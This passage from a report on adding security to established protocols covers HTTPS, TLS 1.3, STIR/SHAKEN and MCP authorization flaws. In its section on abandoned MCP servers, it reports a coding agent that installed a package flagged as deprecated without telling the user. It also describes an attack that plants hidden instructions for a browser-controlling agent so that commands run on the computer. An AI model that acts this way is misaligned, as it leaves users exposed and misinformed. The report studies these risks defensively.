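The two browsers' figures are not directly comparable. Felt, Barnes and colleagues explain in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* that Chrome and Firefox treat stored pages and PDF files differently, and that in 2017 only 0.7% of ordinary Firefox users had agreed to share their data. Browsing habits also affect the figures. If someone opens nine unencrypted search results in separate tabs from one encrypted Google page, 10% of their page loads count as encrypted, but if they open the same results in a single window, going back to Google each time, the share is about 50%. Both browsers nevertheless show fast growth in encryption until about 2020 and little since.

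### Why one website could switch alone

By 2015, every common browser could already verify certificates, though most websites had not yet adopted HTTPS. A site that switched therefore protected its visitors from the first one onward. It also lost hardly any visitors, because it could redirect old HTTP links to the encrypted version. The owner didn't need to wait for other sites and only had to decide whether the benefit justified switching.

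Encryption certificates were expensive and hard to maintain for many small sites. Aas and colleagues found that the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain. Administrators often spent more than an hour installing a certificate, and someone had to repeat the work every year or so. In a 2013 study, about 13% of certificates were so badly configured that some visitors couldn't reach the site, and owners let about 20% of trusted certificates lapse.

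Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015 and removed most of this cost by issuing free certificates automatically. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, such as placing a particular file at a particular address on the site. Once the program has placed the file, Let's Encrypt checks it to confirm that the applicant controls the domain, then issues the certificate. The program installs the certificate and later renews it. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage site operators to automate renewal.

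Browsers reject certificates from authorities that aren't on their trusted lists, which makes it hard for a new certificate authority to get started. Let's Encrypt solved this by having an established authority, IdenTrust, vouch for its certificates, so existing browsers accepted them from the first day. The major browsers and operating systems didn't all accept Let's Encrypt's own root key until August 2018.

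Hosting companies then switched customers over in bulk, much as registries did with routing records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (Price, 2016), a digital rights group that helped create Let's Encrypt, attributed a sizeable part of that year's growth to hosts such as WordPress.com, Shopify and Squarespace making HTTPS the default. Their customers didn't have to do anything. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates, and it had cost about $3 million to run in 2018.

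### Warnings that grew stronger as HTTPS spread

Google and Mozilla made it less attractive for sites to stay with HTTP. According to Timelines' *Timeline of HTTPS adoption*, Google announced around 2014 that HTTPS would count in its search rankings and that Chrome would eventually mark all HTTP pages as insecure. Felt and colleagues note that the ranking signal carried very little weight, so it probably mattered most to site owners who already watched their rankings closely.

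Browser makers also reserved useful features for encrypted pages, such as HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, and access to a visitor's location. An owner who wanted a faster site therefore had to encrypt it, which is the kind of bundling Ozment and Schechter recommend. Changelog's *Let's Encrypt has issued 1 billion certificates* (2020) quotes Let's Encrypt's own view that ease of use drove adoption most, with browsers requiring HTTPS for more features from 2017.

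In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to enter passwords or card numbers on HTTP pages. In July 2018, Chrome started labelling every HTTP page "Not Secure". According to *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026), many people overlook this label, and it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. It also never appears when an HTTP address immediately redirects to another page, although an attacker can interfere with the redirect.

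In 2025, Firefox began trying HTTPS first for every address. If that fails, it uses HTTP without showing an error. Mozilla's *HTTPS-First in Firefox 136* (2025) estimates that this change raised encrypted requests by at least 1.5%.

In October 2026, Chrome went further and began asking all users for permission before it opens a public site without HTTPS. Users can continue to the site or turn the warning off. Chrome asks again about a site only if the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, reports that nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. Google says no other browser asks all users for this permission by default.

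The same warning in 2015 would have interrupted more than half of all page loads, and people would have learned to click through it or moved to another browser. A gatekeeper can therefore be strict only once most parties have complied. Even then, Google prepared for the change by offering the setting as an option in 2022, announcing the date a year ahead, and contacting the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. It was due to turn the warning on in April 2026 for more than a billion users who had chosen extra protection, six months before everyone else.

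How much each measure contributed is unclear. Half of Firefox page loads used HTTPS by early 2017, well before the general "Not Secure" label, so the label itself can't explain the first part of the rise, although website owners already knew it was coming. Felt and colleagues found that the number of top websites using HTTPS by default doubled between early 2016 and early 2017, but free certificates, new hosting defaults and browser pressure all arrived at about the same time. Government orders probably played a small part, since the White House required HTTPS only on federal websites.

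Google can now change Chrome's rules for certificates at short notice. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announces that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting one type of certificate authority key, ECDSA P-256. It presents this as part of the move to quantum-resistant encryption. Visitors to affected sites will see a full-page warning unless the owner has installed a new certificate. Owners have just over three months to prepare, far less than ICANN allowed for its new DNSSEC root key. Automatic renewal makes the deadline manageable for many sites, but website owners have no vote on it.

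### Upgrading TLS without breaking it

Changing the encryption protocol was harder than persuading websites to use it. Engineers published TLS 1.2 in 2008 and began work on TLS 1.3 in 2014 to make connections faster and remove weak options. They finished in 2018, after a long search for a form of the protocol that existing equipment would not block.

A browser starts a TLS connection by telling the server the newest version it supports. A server that supports only older versions should reply with the newest of those, but some servers dropped the connection when they received an unfamiliar version number. Browsers worked around this by retrying with an older version, which let attackers push a connection down to SSL 3.0, a flawed protocol from 1996, by blocking the first attempts. Google researchers demonstrated this attack, known as POODLE, in 2014.

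Some firewalls and other equipment along the route also caused failures, because they inspect the opening messages of a connection and block any that don't look like the TLS versions they were built to handle. When Google turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 in Chrome in early 2017, connections through certain Blue Coat filtering equipment failed, and Google had to turn it off.

The designers responded by making TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2. In the final standard, which Eric Rescorla edited, the browser puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the original version field. It lists the versions it really supports in an extension, a part of the message that older servers ignore. The server's reply also gives the number for 1.2. To get past the equipment between them, both sides can add fields and a dummy message that have no function in TLS 1.3 but make the exchange resemble a resumed TLS 1.2 session. Browsers and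 servers still send these today.

Engineers call this hardening of a protocol "ossification". It can happen without bad intent. A standard may allow many values in a field, but if everyone sends the same one for years, a developer can write a firewall that rejects all the others and still passes every test. The fault shows up only when someone uses a new value. If a browser update introduces one, pages that used to load will fail, and users will blame the browser. The firewall's owner has little reason to replace equipment that seems to work.

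David Benjamin of Google designed a countermeasure called GREASE (Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility), published as a specification in 2020. The browser adds meaningless values, picked at random from a reserved set, to the lists in its opening message. A correctly written server ignores them, but one that rejects unknown values fails immediately with a popular browser, so its developer is likely to find the fault before selling the product. When engineers later introduce a real new value, fewer servers should reject it.

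GREASE can't repair equipment already in use, and it protects only the fields in which browsers send its reserved values. A careless developer could also write code that ignores those values but still rejects other unknown ones. GREASE works best when a client with a large share of traffic adopts it early, before many faulty products exist.

MCP could face the same problem, now that gateways can read parts of its requests. A company might sensibly set its gateway to block every request that contains something unfamiliar, but this would also block a future safeguard, such as a new field with proof of the assistant's identity. Popular assistants could start including harmless unknown extensions now, so that servers and gateways are built to tolerate them. Security teams would then have to decide which unknown items to let through, and some would have good reasons to refuse them all.

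### A phone call with a signature

Caller ID has much the same weakness as email's From line. The caller's equipment or phone company supplies the number, and for most of the phone system's history nobody along the route checked it. Fraudsters could display a bank's number or one from the recipient's area. STIR/SHAKEN is a pair of standards that let phone companies vouch for a caller's number by signing the call.

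Suppose the hotel phones the traveller about the booking. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) describes the steps. The hotel's phone company creates a signed token containing the calling number, the company's name and a letter grade. The token travels with the call through any carriers in between. The traveller's phone company fetches the signer's public key, verifies the token, and can use the result to label or block the call. A phone company needs a certificate from an approved authority to sign calls, and the industry's governing body can withdraw the company's right to one.

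The letter grade, called the attestation level, states how much the signing company knows about its customer.

| Level | What the signing company vouches for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, who may use this number | The hotel calls from its own line |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but hasn't confirmed the right to the number | The hotel's call centre displays a number from another phone company |
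| C (gateway) | Only where the call entered its network | A call arrives from a foreign carrier |

Even an A says nothing about whether the caller is honest.

The phone industry set up SHAKEN and its governing body, STI-GA, in 2018, according to STI-GA (2026). In December 2019, Congress passed the TRACED Act, a law against abusive robocalls (automated calls, often with a recorded message). The act directed the telecoms regulator, the FCC, to require STIR/SHAKEN by 30 June 2021 and to grant extra time in cases of undue hardship. Nearly all of those extensions have expired, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), but an exemption for older networks has no fixed end.

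### Signatures lost on older networks

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls with internet technology. A call loses its signature if it passes through an older network at any point, even if the first and last companies have modern equipment. The law postponed the requirement for older networks until a suitable method had been developed and was reasonably available. Meanwhile, their operators had to upgrade or show that they were taking part in efforts to develop one. In April 2025 the FCC proposed a deadline for them to adopt one of the methods the industry had since developed.

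A small share of old networks can remove the signatures from many calls. If every call started with a signature and crossed three networks at random, and 20% of networks were old, only 51% of signatures would survive (0.8³). This example is hypothetical, but the real figure is close. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) found that 54.8% of calls received by hundreds of phone companies arrived signed. This was the highest share TransNexus had recorded, up from the 42.8% that the FCC cited for the six months to January 2025. TransNexus sells call authentication software, so its customers may not be typical.

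Signed calls are much more common between large carriers. TNS (2024), a company that analyses calls for carriers, found that 85% of traffic between the seven largest was signed in 2023, but only 17% of calls from those carriers to smaller ones arrived with a signature. The share between the largest carriers had barely changed by the first half of 2025, when it was 84% (TNS, 2025).

Some of the loss may be deliberate. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* raises the suspicion that certain companies route calls through older networks to remove their own names from them. It offers no proof, but such companies would have a clear motive, because the signature helps investigators trace an illegal call to its source.

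### Robocalls after the law

Americans still get about as many robocalls as they did when the signing deadline passed in 2021. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reported 44.5 billion in the first ten months of 2025, just under 2% more than in the same period of 2024. At that rate, the total for the year would be about 53 billion. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, counted about 58.5 billion in 2019 and about 50 billion in 2021. Volume was falling by late 2025, with October's total nearly 24% lower than a year earlier.

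These totals are an imperfect test of STIR/SHAKEN. They include wanted calls, such as appointment reminders. The standards were meant to stop callers from displaying false numbers, not to stop automated calls, so a robocaller can rent a real number and get a valid signature. There might also have been more robocalls without the law.

A better test is whether the signatures help to tell good calls from bad ones. TransNexus found that 3.2% of all calls in August 2026 were robocalls. The rate was 1.6% for calls graded A, 3.8% for B and 7.8% for C, so the grade helps somewhat. But knowing only that a call is signed helps little, because the average for all graded calls, weighted by how often each grade appeared, was about 2.9%, barely lower than the rate for all calls.

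The ten signing companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A, the top grade, to 71% of the calls they signed. When the FCC asked for comments on how well the system worked, five respondents complained about improper A grades and eight about older networks, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. In February 2026, TNS reported less confidence that calls with an A are legitimate.

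Each phone company grades its own customers, so the grades depend on companies that profit from the calls. One firm told the FCC that carriers earn money from the volume of traffic, not its integrity. A strict company may also lose business to a lax one. The law requiring companies to attach signatures couldn't by itself make them careful about what they signed.

The FCC has therefore turned to controlling who may connect. Phone companies must register in its Robocall Mitigation Database and may accept calls directly only from other companies listed there. Removal from the database cuts a company off from the US phone network. The database has over 11,000 filings, and the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) proposes stronger checks to keep out companies that re-register after removal. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC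 also voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to US phone numbers.

This approach could work if the problem is concentrated. One analysis submitted to the FCC attributed 80% of the illegal calls it examined to 25 carriers. In May 2026 the FCC proposed rules, not yet adopted, that would require every phone company to investigate the companies that send it calls and to refuse unsigned calls over modern connections. The proposal would also write the rules for A, B and C attestations into the FCC's own regulations.

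### What browsers and the law could each do

Google could get websites to adopt HTTPS because it was useful to them and had become cheap. Many phone companies stood to lose money by screening their customers, and no company had the influence over the phone system that Google had over the web through Chrome. A law could still force phone companies to take part. The largest carriers now sign most of the calls they exchange, and the FCC can use the register to exclude offenders. However, the FCC can't require foreign phone companies to sign calls, so it has to act through the US companies that accept their calls.

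Google could also apply pressure more easily, because Chrome can show a warning and let the user decide, and Google can test the warning on a small group first. A phone, by contrast, rings before anyone knows what the call is about, and an unsigned call may come from a hospital or a relative. FCC rules require phone companies to make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency services.

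As with email, neither web encryption nor caller ID authentication shows whether the other party is honest. A fraudster can get a free certificate for a fake hotel website, and a robocaller can get an A, the highest level of caller ID attestation.

Both retrofits also exempted equipment that couldn't take part, with very different consequences. Chrome doesn't warn about private addresses such as 192.168.0.1, which many home routers use, because they have no single owner to whom an authority could issue a certificate. Excluding these addresses raises the encrypted share on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%, according to Thompson and colleagues, so they account for most of the unencrypted share there. The harm is limited because an attacker would need to be on the same local network to exploit them. The exempt phone networks, by contrast, carry calls between other companies and remove the signatures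 those companies have paid to add.

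## MCP: adding authorization after launch

The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, had no rules for authorization, meaning how a server decides what a caller may do. Its maintainers added them in the second version, four months later, and have tightened them in each version since. Email, internet routing and the phone network, by contrast, had been in use for decades before engineers gave senders a way to prove who they were. But MCP server operators have been much slower to adopt the rules than the maintainers were to add them.

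### How an assistant logs in

The first version of MCP left authorization entirely to whoever built the server (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). MCP began as a way to connect an application to programs that the user already trusted, running on the same computer. But if a server is on the public internet and has no login, anyone who finds its address can list its tools and call them.

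In March 2025, the maintainers adopted OAuth 2.1. For the hotel booking, the process now works like this:

1. The assistant calls the hotel's server without a token. The server refuses and points to its login server, the system that checks the traveller's identity and issues tokens.
2. The assistant registers with the login server, which gives it an identifier.
3. The assistant opens the login page in the traveller's browser. The traveller logs in and approves the request.
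4. The login server sends the browser to the assistant's return address with a one-time code.
5. The assistant exchanges the code for a token and attaches the token to its calls.

An attacker who intercepts the code in step 4 could exchange it for a token before the assistant does. The March 2025 version therefore requires assistants to use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The assistant generates a secret, sends a scrambled form of it in step 3 and reveals the original in step 5. The login server checks that the two match, so an attacker can't exchange a stolen code without the secret.

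### The attacks that later versions address

The June 2025 version ties each token to one server. Suppose the traveller also connects the assistant to a restaurant guide, and the guide and the hotel use the same login server. If a token works at both, a malicious guide could use the token it receives to change the hotel booking. Under the new rule, the assistant names the server each token is for, and each server must reject tokens meant for another. The hotel is protected only if its own server makes that check.

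The November 2025 version deals with registration, which is harder for assistants than for most websites. A website that offers Google login registers with Google once, by hand, but an assistant may encounter thousands of servers its developer has never heard of. The March 2025 version recommended dynamic client registration, in which the assistant sends its name and return address and immediately gets an identifier.

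An attacker can also register, using the name of a well-known assistant and their own return address, and then send the traveller a link to the hotel's real login page. If the traveller approves, the login server sends the code to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the process and knows the secret.

The preferred method now uses a client metadata document, which the assistant's developer publishes online. The document lists the assistant's name and permitted return addresses, and its web address serves as the assistant's identifier. The login server fetches the document and rejects any return address that isn't in it. An attacker can publish such a document only on a website they control, which makes it harder to pose as a known assistant.

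The maintainers deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026. It still works, but new software should avoid it. The authorization rules from Model Context Protocol (2026) keep it as an option for login servers that don't yet support the new method.

This fallback leaves the original weakness open, because an attacker can still register the old way at any login server that allows it, even if every legitimate assistant switches to metadata documents. If a hotel turns off dynamic registration, it locks out assistants that support no other method. It can instead keep dynamic registration but accept only return addresses on an approved list, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. Assistants whose addresses are already on the list would not need to change.

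The July 2026 version also addresses the "mix-up" attack. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* explains that an assistant may be registered with a dozen login servers, and an attacker can try to make it attribute a reply to the wrong one. Suppose the traveller connects to a dishonest restaurant guide that runs its own login server. That server forwards the browser to the hotel's login page. The traveller approves, and the hotel's login server returns a code. The assistant mistakenly treats the code as coming from the guide, so it sends the guide both the code and the PKCE secret. The guide can then exchange them for a token to the traveller's hotel account.

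To fix this, the login server can include its name in the reply so that the assistant can check it against the server it meant to use. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) requires assistants to check the name if it is present, but only recommends that login servers include it. Until the hotel's login server includes its name, the assistant can't make this check. In the May announcement of the test version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers said that under a future version, assistants will be expected to reject replies without a name. This follows Thaler's advice to announce the next phase in advance, although they gave no date.

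A related rule stops assistants from reusing a registration obtained from one login server at another, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains.

All these rules apply only to servers that choose to use authorization. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login systems, notes that authorization is still optional in the July 2026 version.

### What the Fudan study found

In May 2026 Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, reported how public MCP servers handled authorization. They searched for traces typical of MCP with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems. They then sent the protocol's opening message to 28,715 candidates and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found only one that wasn't an MCP server.

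| How callers get access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A fixed key works much like a shared password. It can be enough for a server with one user, but it offers no standard way for many users to log in and give consent.

The number of open servers overstates the risk. Most of those the researchers checked at random appeared to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, that let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The study doesn't report how many servers the researchers checked, so the share of open servers that expose real data is unknown.

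The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in each. The most common were these:

| Flaw | What it lets an attacker do | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Registration accepts any return address | Register their own address and receive the user's code | 114 (95.8%) |
| The login server doesn't insist on PKCE | Use a stolen code without the secret | 81 (68.1%) |
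| The approval page doesn't show the return address | Hide where the code will go | 72 (60.5%) |
| The login server accepts an altered return address | Divert the code from a registered assistant | 28 (23.5%) |
| The login server accepts an unregistered identifier | Pose as a familiar assistant | 12 (10.1%) |

One server for managing documents accepted an altered return address and did not require PKCE. Together, these flaws let an attacker take over an account if its owner clicked a forged link and approved the request. The team reported its findings to the operators and obtained nine public vulnerability numbers, seven of them for the return address flaw in registration.

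The 119 servers are not a random sample. The team could automate its tests only on servers with dynamic registration, which 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised. It removed 387 duplicates, 32 that needed no login after all, 573 that it could not test, and seven that skipped the user's approval. Of those it could not test, 316 had strict corporate access controls, so the sample probably excludes many of the better protected servers.

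The 96% rate for the registration flaw therefore doesn't apply to OAuth servers in general. Servers without dynamic registration can't have this flaw, so at most about 46% of the 2,428 servers have it. The confirmed cases put the minimum at about 5%.

The scan could also miss servers inside private networks, behind firewalls or behind content delivery services, which relay traffic for many large websites.

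Other OAuth systems have similar flaws. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 OAuth providers, in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. PKCE could be bypassed at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. Because they adopted OAuth, MCP's maintainers didn't have to design a login system, but developers made familiar OAuth mistakes when implementing it.

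Zhou and colleagues attribute the problems partly to how quickly MCP's authorization requirements grew. Within about a year, the protocol went from having none to having a fairly complete framework, and many developers seem to have built just enough for the login to work. They used dynamic registration because it was convenient and common OAuth software already included it, but they didn't add the necessary restrictions.

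### Is authentication becoming more common?

Later measurements give higher figures for unprotected servers, but they don't show that the situation has become worse.

| Source | Date | Servers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% had no authentication, and 69.55% had no OAuth |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 414 tested servers | 91.8% had no OAuth |
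| Aleinikov | December 2026 | 8,774 remote servers | 53% had no authentication |

Padilla tested 414 of the 640 servers he confirmed. His 91.8% includes servers protected by a fixed key, so the closest comparison is with the 69.55% in the Fudan study. *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) used data from AllMCPs, which covers a different set of servers. To show a trend, someone would have to repeat one method on comparable servers. Even then, test servers that appear and vanish within days could hide a change among the servers people rely on.

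Automated security ratings are also a poor guide to progress. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a July study in which existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky. The study concluded that these warnings were unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

### The July 2026 redesign

Until July 2026, an assistant had to open a session before it could call a tool over the web. It sent an `initialize` message with its version and features, and the server replied with a session number that every later request had to include. A hotel chain that ran its server on several machines had to send each assistant's requests to the machine that had opened its session, or let all the machines share their session records.

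The new version removes the opening exchange and the session number. Each request carries the necessary details, so any copy of the server can answer it. An assistant can first request the server's features with a `server/discover` message, but doesn't have to.

Servers must also reject requests in which the tool name in the header differs from the one in the body. Otherwise an assistant could get past a company's gateway by putting `view_booking` in the header and `cancel_booking` in the body.

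Developers had asked for this redesign because it makes large services easier to run, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The redesign gives operators who don't care about security a reason to upgrade to the version that also tightens the authorization rules, but they can adopt the new message format and still require no login.

The old and new formats don't match, so software has to support both during the transition. The Agentic AI Foundation suggests that organisations that control both clients and servers upgrade the clients first, because an updated client can still work with older servers. An operator that upgrades only the server may have to keep supporting the old format for clients it doesn't control.

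The maintainers published the test version on 21 May 2026 and gave developers ten weeks to try it before the final release. Engineers had worked on TLS 1.3 for four years and had to make it look like TLS 1.2. MCP was probably easier to change because it was less than two years old and many developers relied on a few official libraries. Little equipment between clients and servers yet depended on the old format.

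### Twelve months' notice

MCP previously had no formal policy for removing features, so breaking changes could come without warning, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The July 2026 version introduced a policy that requires maintainers to wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature before removing it. Maintainers also keep a public register of deprecated features. They said they don't intend breaking changes as large as the July redesign to become normal.

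The policy makes upgrades easier to plan, but it also keeps unsafe features in the specification longer. Dynamic registration can't be removed before late July 2027. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets releases for the last Tuesday of March and September, so the first regular release that could omit dynamic registration is the one on 28 September 2027. Even after its removal, login servers that offer it will continue to do so until somebody changes their settings or software.

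New safeguards can arrive sooner. The next version is due on 30 March 2027. Under the regular schedule, proposals must be final two and a half months before a release, so the deadline would be mid-January. Proposals that miss it wait for the following release. A safeguard proposed in February 2027 could therefore enter the specification in September at the earliest, which is still far faster than DMARC, which took years to join the standards track.

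The maintainers also won't finalise a change to the core protocol until the official test suite covers it. They grade official libraries against that suite, so a library that ignores a new rule is easier to spot. The grades don't cover the servers and assistants that developers build with the libraries.

### Who has moved to the new version

The official libraries quickly added support for the new specification. Model Context Protocol's *Beta SDKs for the 2026-07-28 MCP Spec Release Candidate Are Here* (2026) announced test releases for Python, TypeScript, Go and C# in June, a month before the specification became final. All four supported the new version on release day. The Ruby library later fully supported it too, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

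Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that cloud platforms and tool vendors announced support within days, and that some had already put it into production. But Anthropic said on release day that it was still rolling out support across its Claude products.

These announcements show that developers can use the new version, but nobody appears to have published a count of the servers or clients that have switched. Since every request now includes its protocol version, large AI applications and hosting companies could measure adoption from their own traffic.

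Older library versions also remain in use. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a mistake in the official Python library that let a malicious server redirect the login process. The maintainers fixed both the 1.x and 2.x lines, which protects developers who haven't moved to 2.x but also removes one reason for them to move. Developers on either line still have to install the update.

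### Abandoned servers that AI agents remember

Updates don't help software that its developers no longer maintain. In November 2026, the security company Glow Labs reported that AI coding agents were installing abandoned MCP servers on developers' computers (Zorz, 2026, *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*).

A developer might ask an agent to set up a connection to GitHub without naming a server. GitHub maintains its own server, but in one case that Glow Labs documented, the agent chose an old example server from Anthropic. Its code archive carries a notice that the server will not receive security updates.

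Glow Labs reviewed transcripts of real sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the name from its model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old server by name. The pattern appeared in several products, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Because the study covered only sessions with a deprecated server, it doesn't show how often agents install or suggest one overall.

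The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, roughly a million times a month. Agents account for an unknown share of these downloads, and repeated automatic downloads inflate the total, as they do for MCP's libraries.

Four of the old servers' flaws are severe. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker who gets the agent to read hidden instructions can use the flaw to run any command on the computer, even though the developer approved only web browsing. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. Glow Labs knew of no attack that had used the flaw.

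Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) reports the same habit with other developer tools. An old tool may have ten years of tutorials and sample code, while its replacement has six months of announcements and documentation, so a model trained on both will tend to choose the old one. The article offers this explanation without measurements, but it supports the view that the problem extends beyond a few MCP servers.

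### Why this is a new kind of lock-in

In the older systems, outdated software lasted mainly because nobody replaced it, though some new products also contained old code, such as the router firmware that lacked ICANN's new key. Coding agents can bring new users to an old version because their models were trained on the many things people once wrote about it. The maintainers can stop supporting that version, but they can't remove its name from a model that has already been trained.

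This could change how quickly an installed base shrinks. In the earlier example, owners replaced 5% of old installations each month while new installations added 2%, leaving 69% of the original number after a year. If agents raised the additions to 5%, the number of old installations would not fall. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured either one for MCP.

The same tendency may affect authorization in new servers. Most guides published before July 2026 describe dynamic registration as a normal choice, and WorkOS notes that most had not been updated by September. A coding agent that learned from them may well use dynamic registration in a new server, even though the maintainers are trying to retire it. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether AI had written the servers they examined, so this is a plausible risk rather than a finding.

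Letting the agent look up a package before installing it isn't always enough. In one session, an agent checked the public registry, received a message that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. Ordinary security tools may also miss the installation because the agent often starts the server with a command that downloads and runs it directly, without adding it to the project's list of components.

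Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, told Zorz that the makers of coding agents could refuse deprecated servers or warn the user, but that this works only if all of them do it. Ending the problem everywhere would require them all to act, but each company could immediately protect its own users, including those who already have such a server. Retraining models to stop using old names would be much more expensive. A repaired package would protect everyone who installs the update, but the package's owners have declined to make one.

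Abandoned servers on the web pose a related risk. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company Ox Security studied 15,465 servers in three public registries. More than 2% of the 5,095 web hostnames it checked no longer led anywhere, and some of those were for sale. A buyer could put a malicious server at an address that assistants already have in their settings. OAuth wouldn't necessarily expose the change, because the new owner controls the address.

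### Where each safeguard has stalled

Adding authorization to MCP has gone quickly in the stages that its maintainers and library developers control, but results are weaker or unknown in the stages where thousands of separate operators have to act.

| Safeguard | Written into MCP | Evidence of use | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth login | March 2025 | 30.45% of servers in the Fudan scan, 14 months later | The server still conforms, because login is optional |
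| Tokens tied to one server | June 2025 | WorkOS says many servers omit it but gives no count | A server that doesn't check may accept a token meant for another |
| Client metadata documents | November 2025 | No count | Assistants can fall back to dynamic registration |
| Login server's name in replies | July 2026 | No count | Assistants can still accept the reply |

Weak incentives explain only part of the gap. A hotel that requires a login protects its own customers immediately, whatever other servers do. In that respect, OAuth is closer to web encryption than to the filtering of forged source addresses. Popular assistants can already log in, so a hotel with real bookings has good reason to require a login. Owners of test servers have little to protect, and some owners, like the company with the open customer database, don't realise they have left anything exposed.

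The time it takes is a more likely obstacle for those who do try. The maintainers report that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. Some of the July 2026 changes should help. For example, login servers often treated desktop assistants as websites and rejected their return addresses, so assistants that register dynamically must now specify which kind of application they are.

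The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, stable since mid-2026, lets a company grant its staff access to many servers through its own login system. One administrator can then do work that each employee would otherwise repeat, much as internet registries made it possible to sign routing records in bulk.

Organisations can add authorization without waiting for every old server to be updated. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft and the US National Security Agency both recommend central controls in front of MCP servers. A gateway can reject calls without a valid token even if the server behind it would accept them. However, it can't reject calls to an abandoned server that a coding agent has just started on an employee's laptop.

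## Human approval, audit records and revocation in agent protocols

The hotel's server can use a valid token to check whose account an assistant may use. The token doesn't show that anyone approved a particular booking, and it can't stop work that another agent has already begun. MCP and A2A both have features that go beyond access control, but most are optional, and some important features don't exist yet.

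| Function | MCP, July 2026 version | A2A 1.0 | Missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A server may question the user if the client supports it | An agent can pause a task to request approval | Rules on which actions need approval |
| Records | Standard names for tracing data, while an older logging feature is being retired | Recommended logging and an optional tracing extension | A log that reveals tampering |
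| Delegated identity | Planned | Optional signatures on agent cards | Standard proof of who delegated what to whom |
| Revocation and stopping | Long-running tasks, in an optional extension | A cancel request that may fail | A way to stop work or withdraw permission along a whole chain of agents |

### Asking a person before acting

In MCP, a server can interrupt a call to ask the user a question. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) allows the server to send either a short form for the assistant to display or a link to a web page. The server must use a link for passwords and payment details, so that they never pass through the assistant. The user can accept, decline or close the question without choosing.

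The assistant must show which server sent the question and offer a clear way to refuse, but its developer decides the rest of the question's appearance. The server may also suggest answers, which the assistant should pre-fill. The hotel's form could therefore appear with "Yes, pay 40 euros more" already selected.

Neither the assistant nor the hotel has to support asking the user questions. If the assistant hasn't declared that it can display them, the hotel has to refuse the change or make it without asking.

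Even when an answer comes back, the hotel can't be sure it came from a person. With a form, the server receives only the assistant's report that the user accepted, and a developer could write an assistant that accepts everything automatically. With a link, the hotel can ask the traveller to log in on the hotel's own page, which is harder to fake but takes longer. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists proof of human presence among the topics its maintainers are discussing, without a commitment to add it.

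A2A handles approval by pausing the task. An agent that needs a credential or a decision moves its task to the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains what it needs. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives human approval before a destructive action as one example. The client can ask a person or handle the request itself. If the client is working for another agent, it can also pause its own task and pass the request to that agent. A question from the hotel's agent could reach the traveller through the travel agency in this way.

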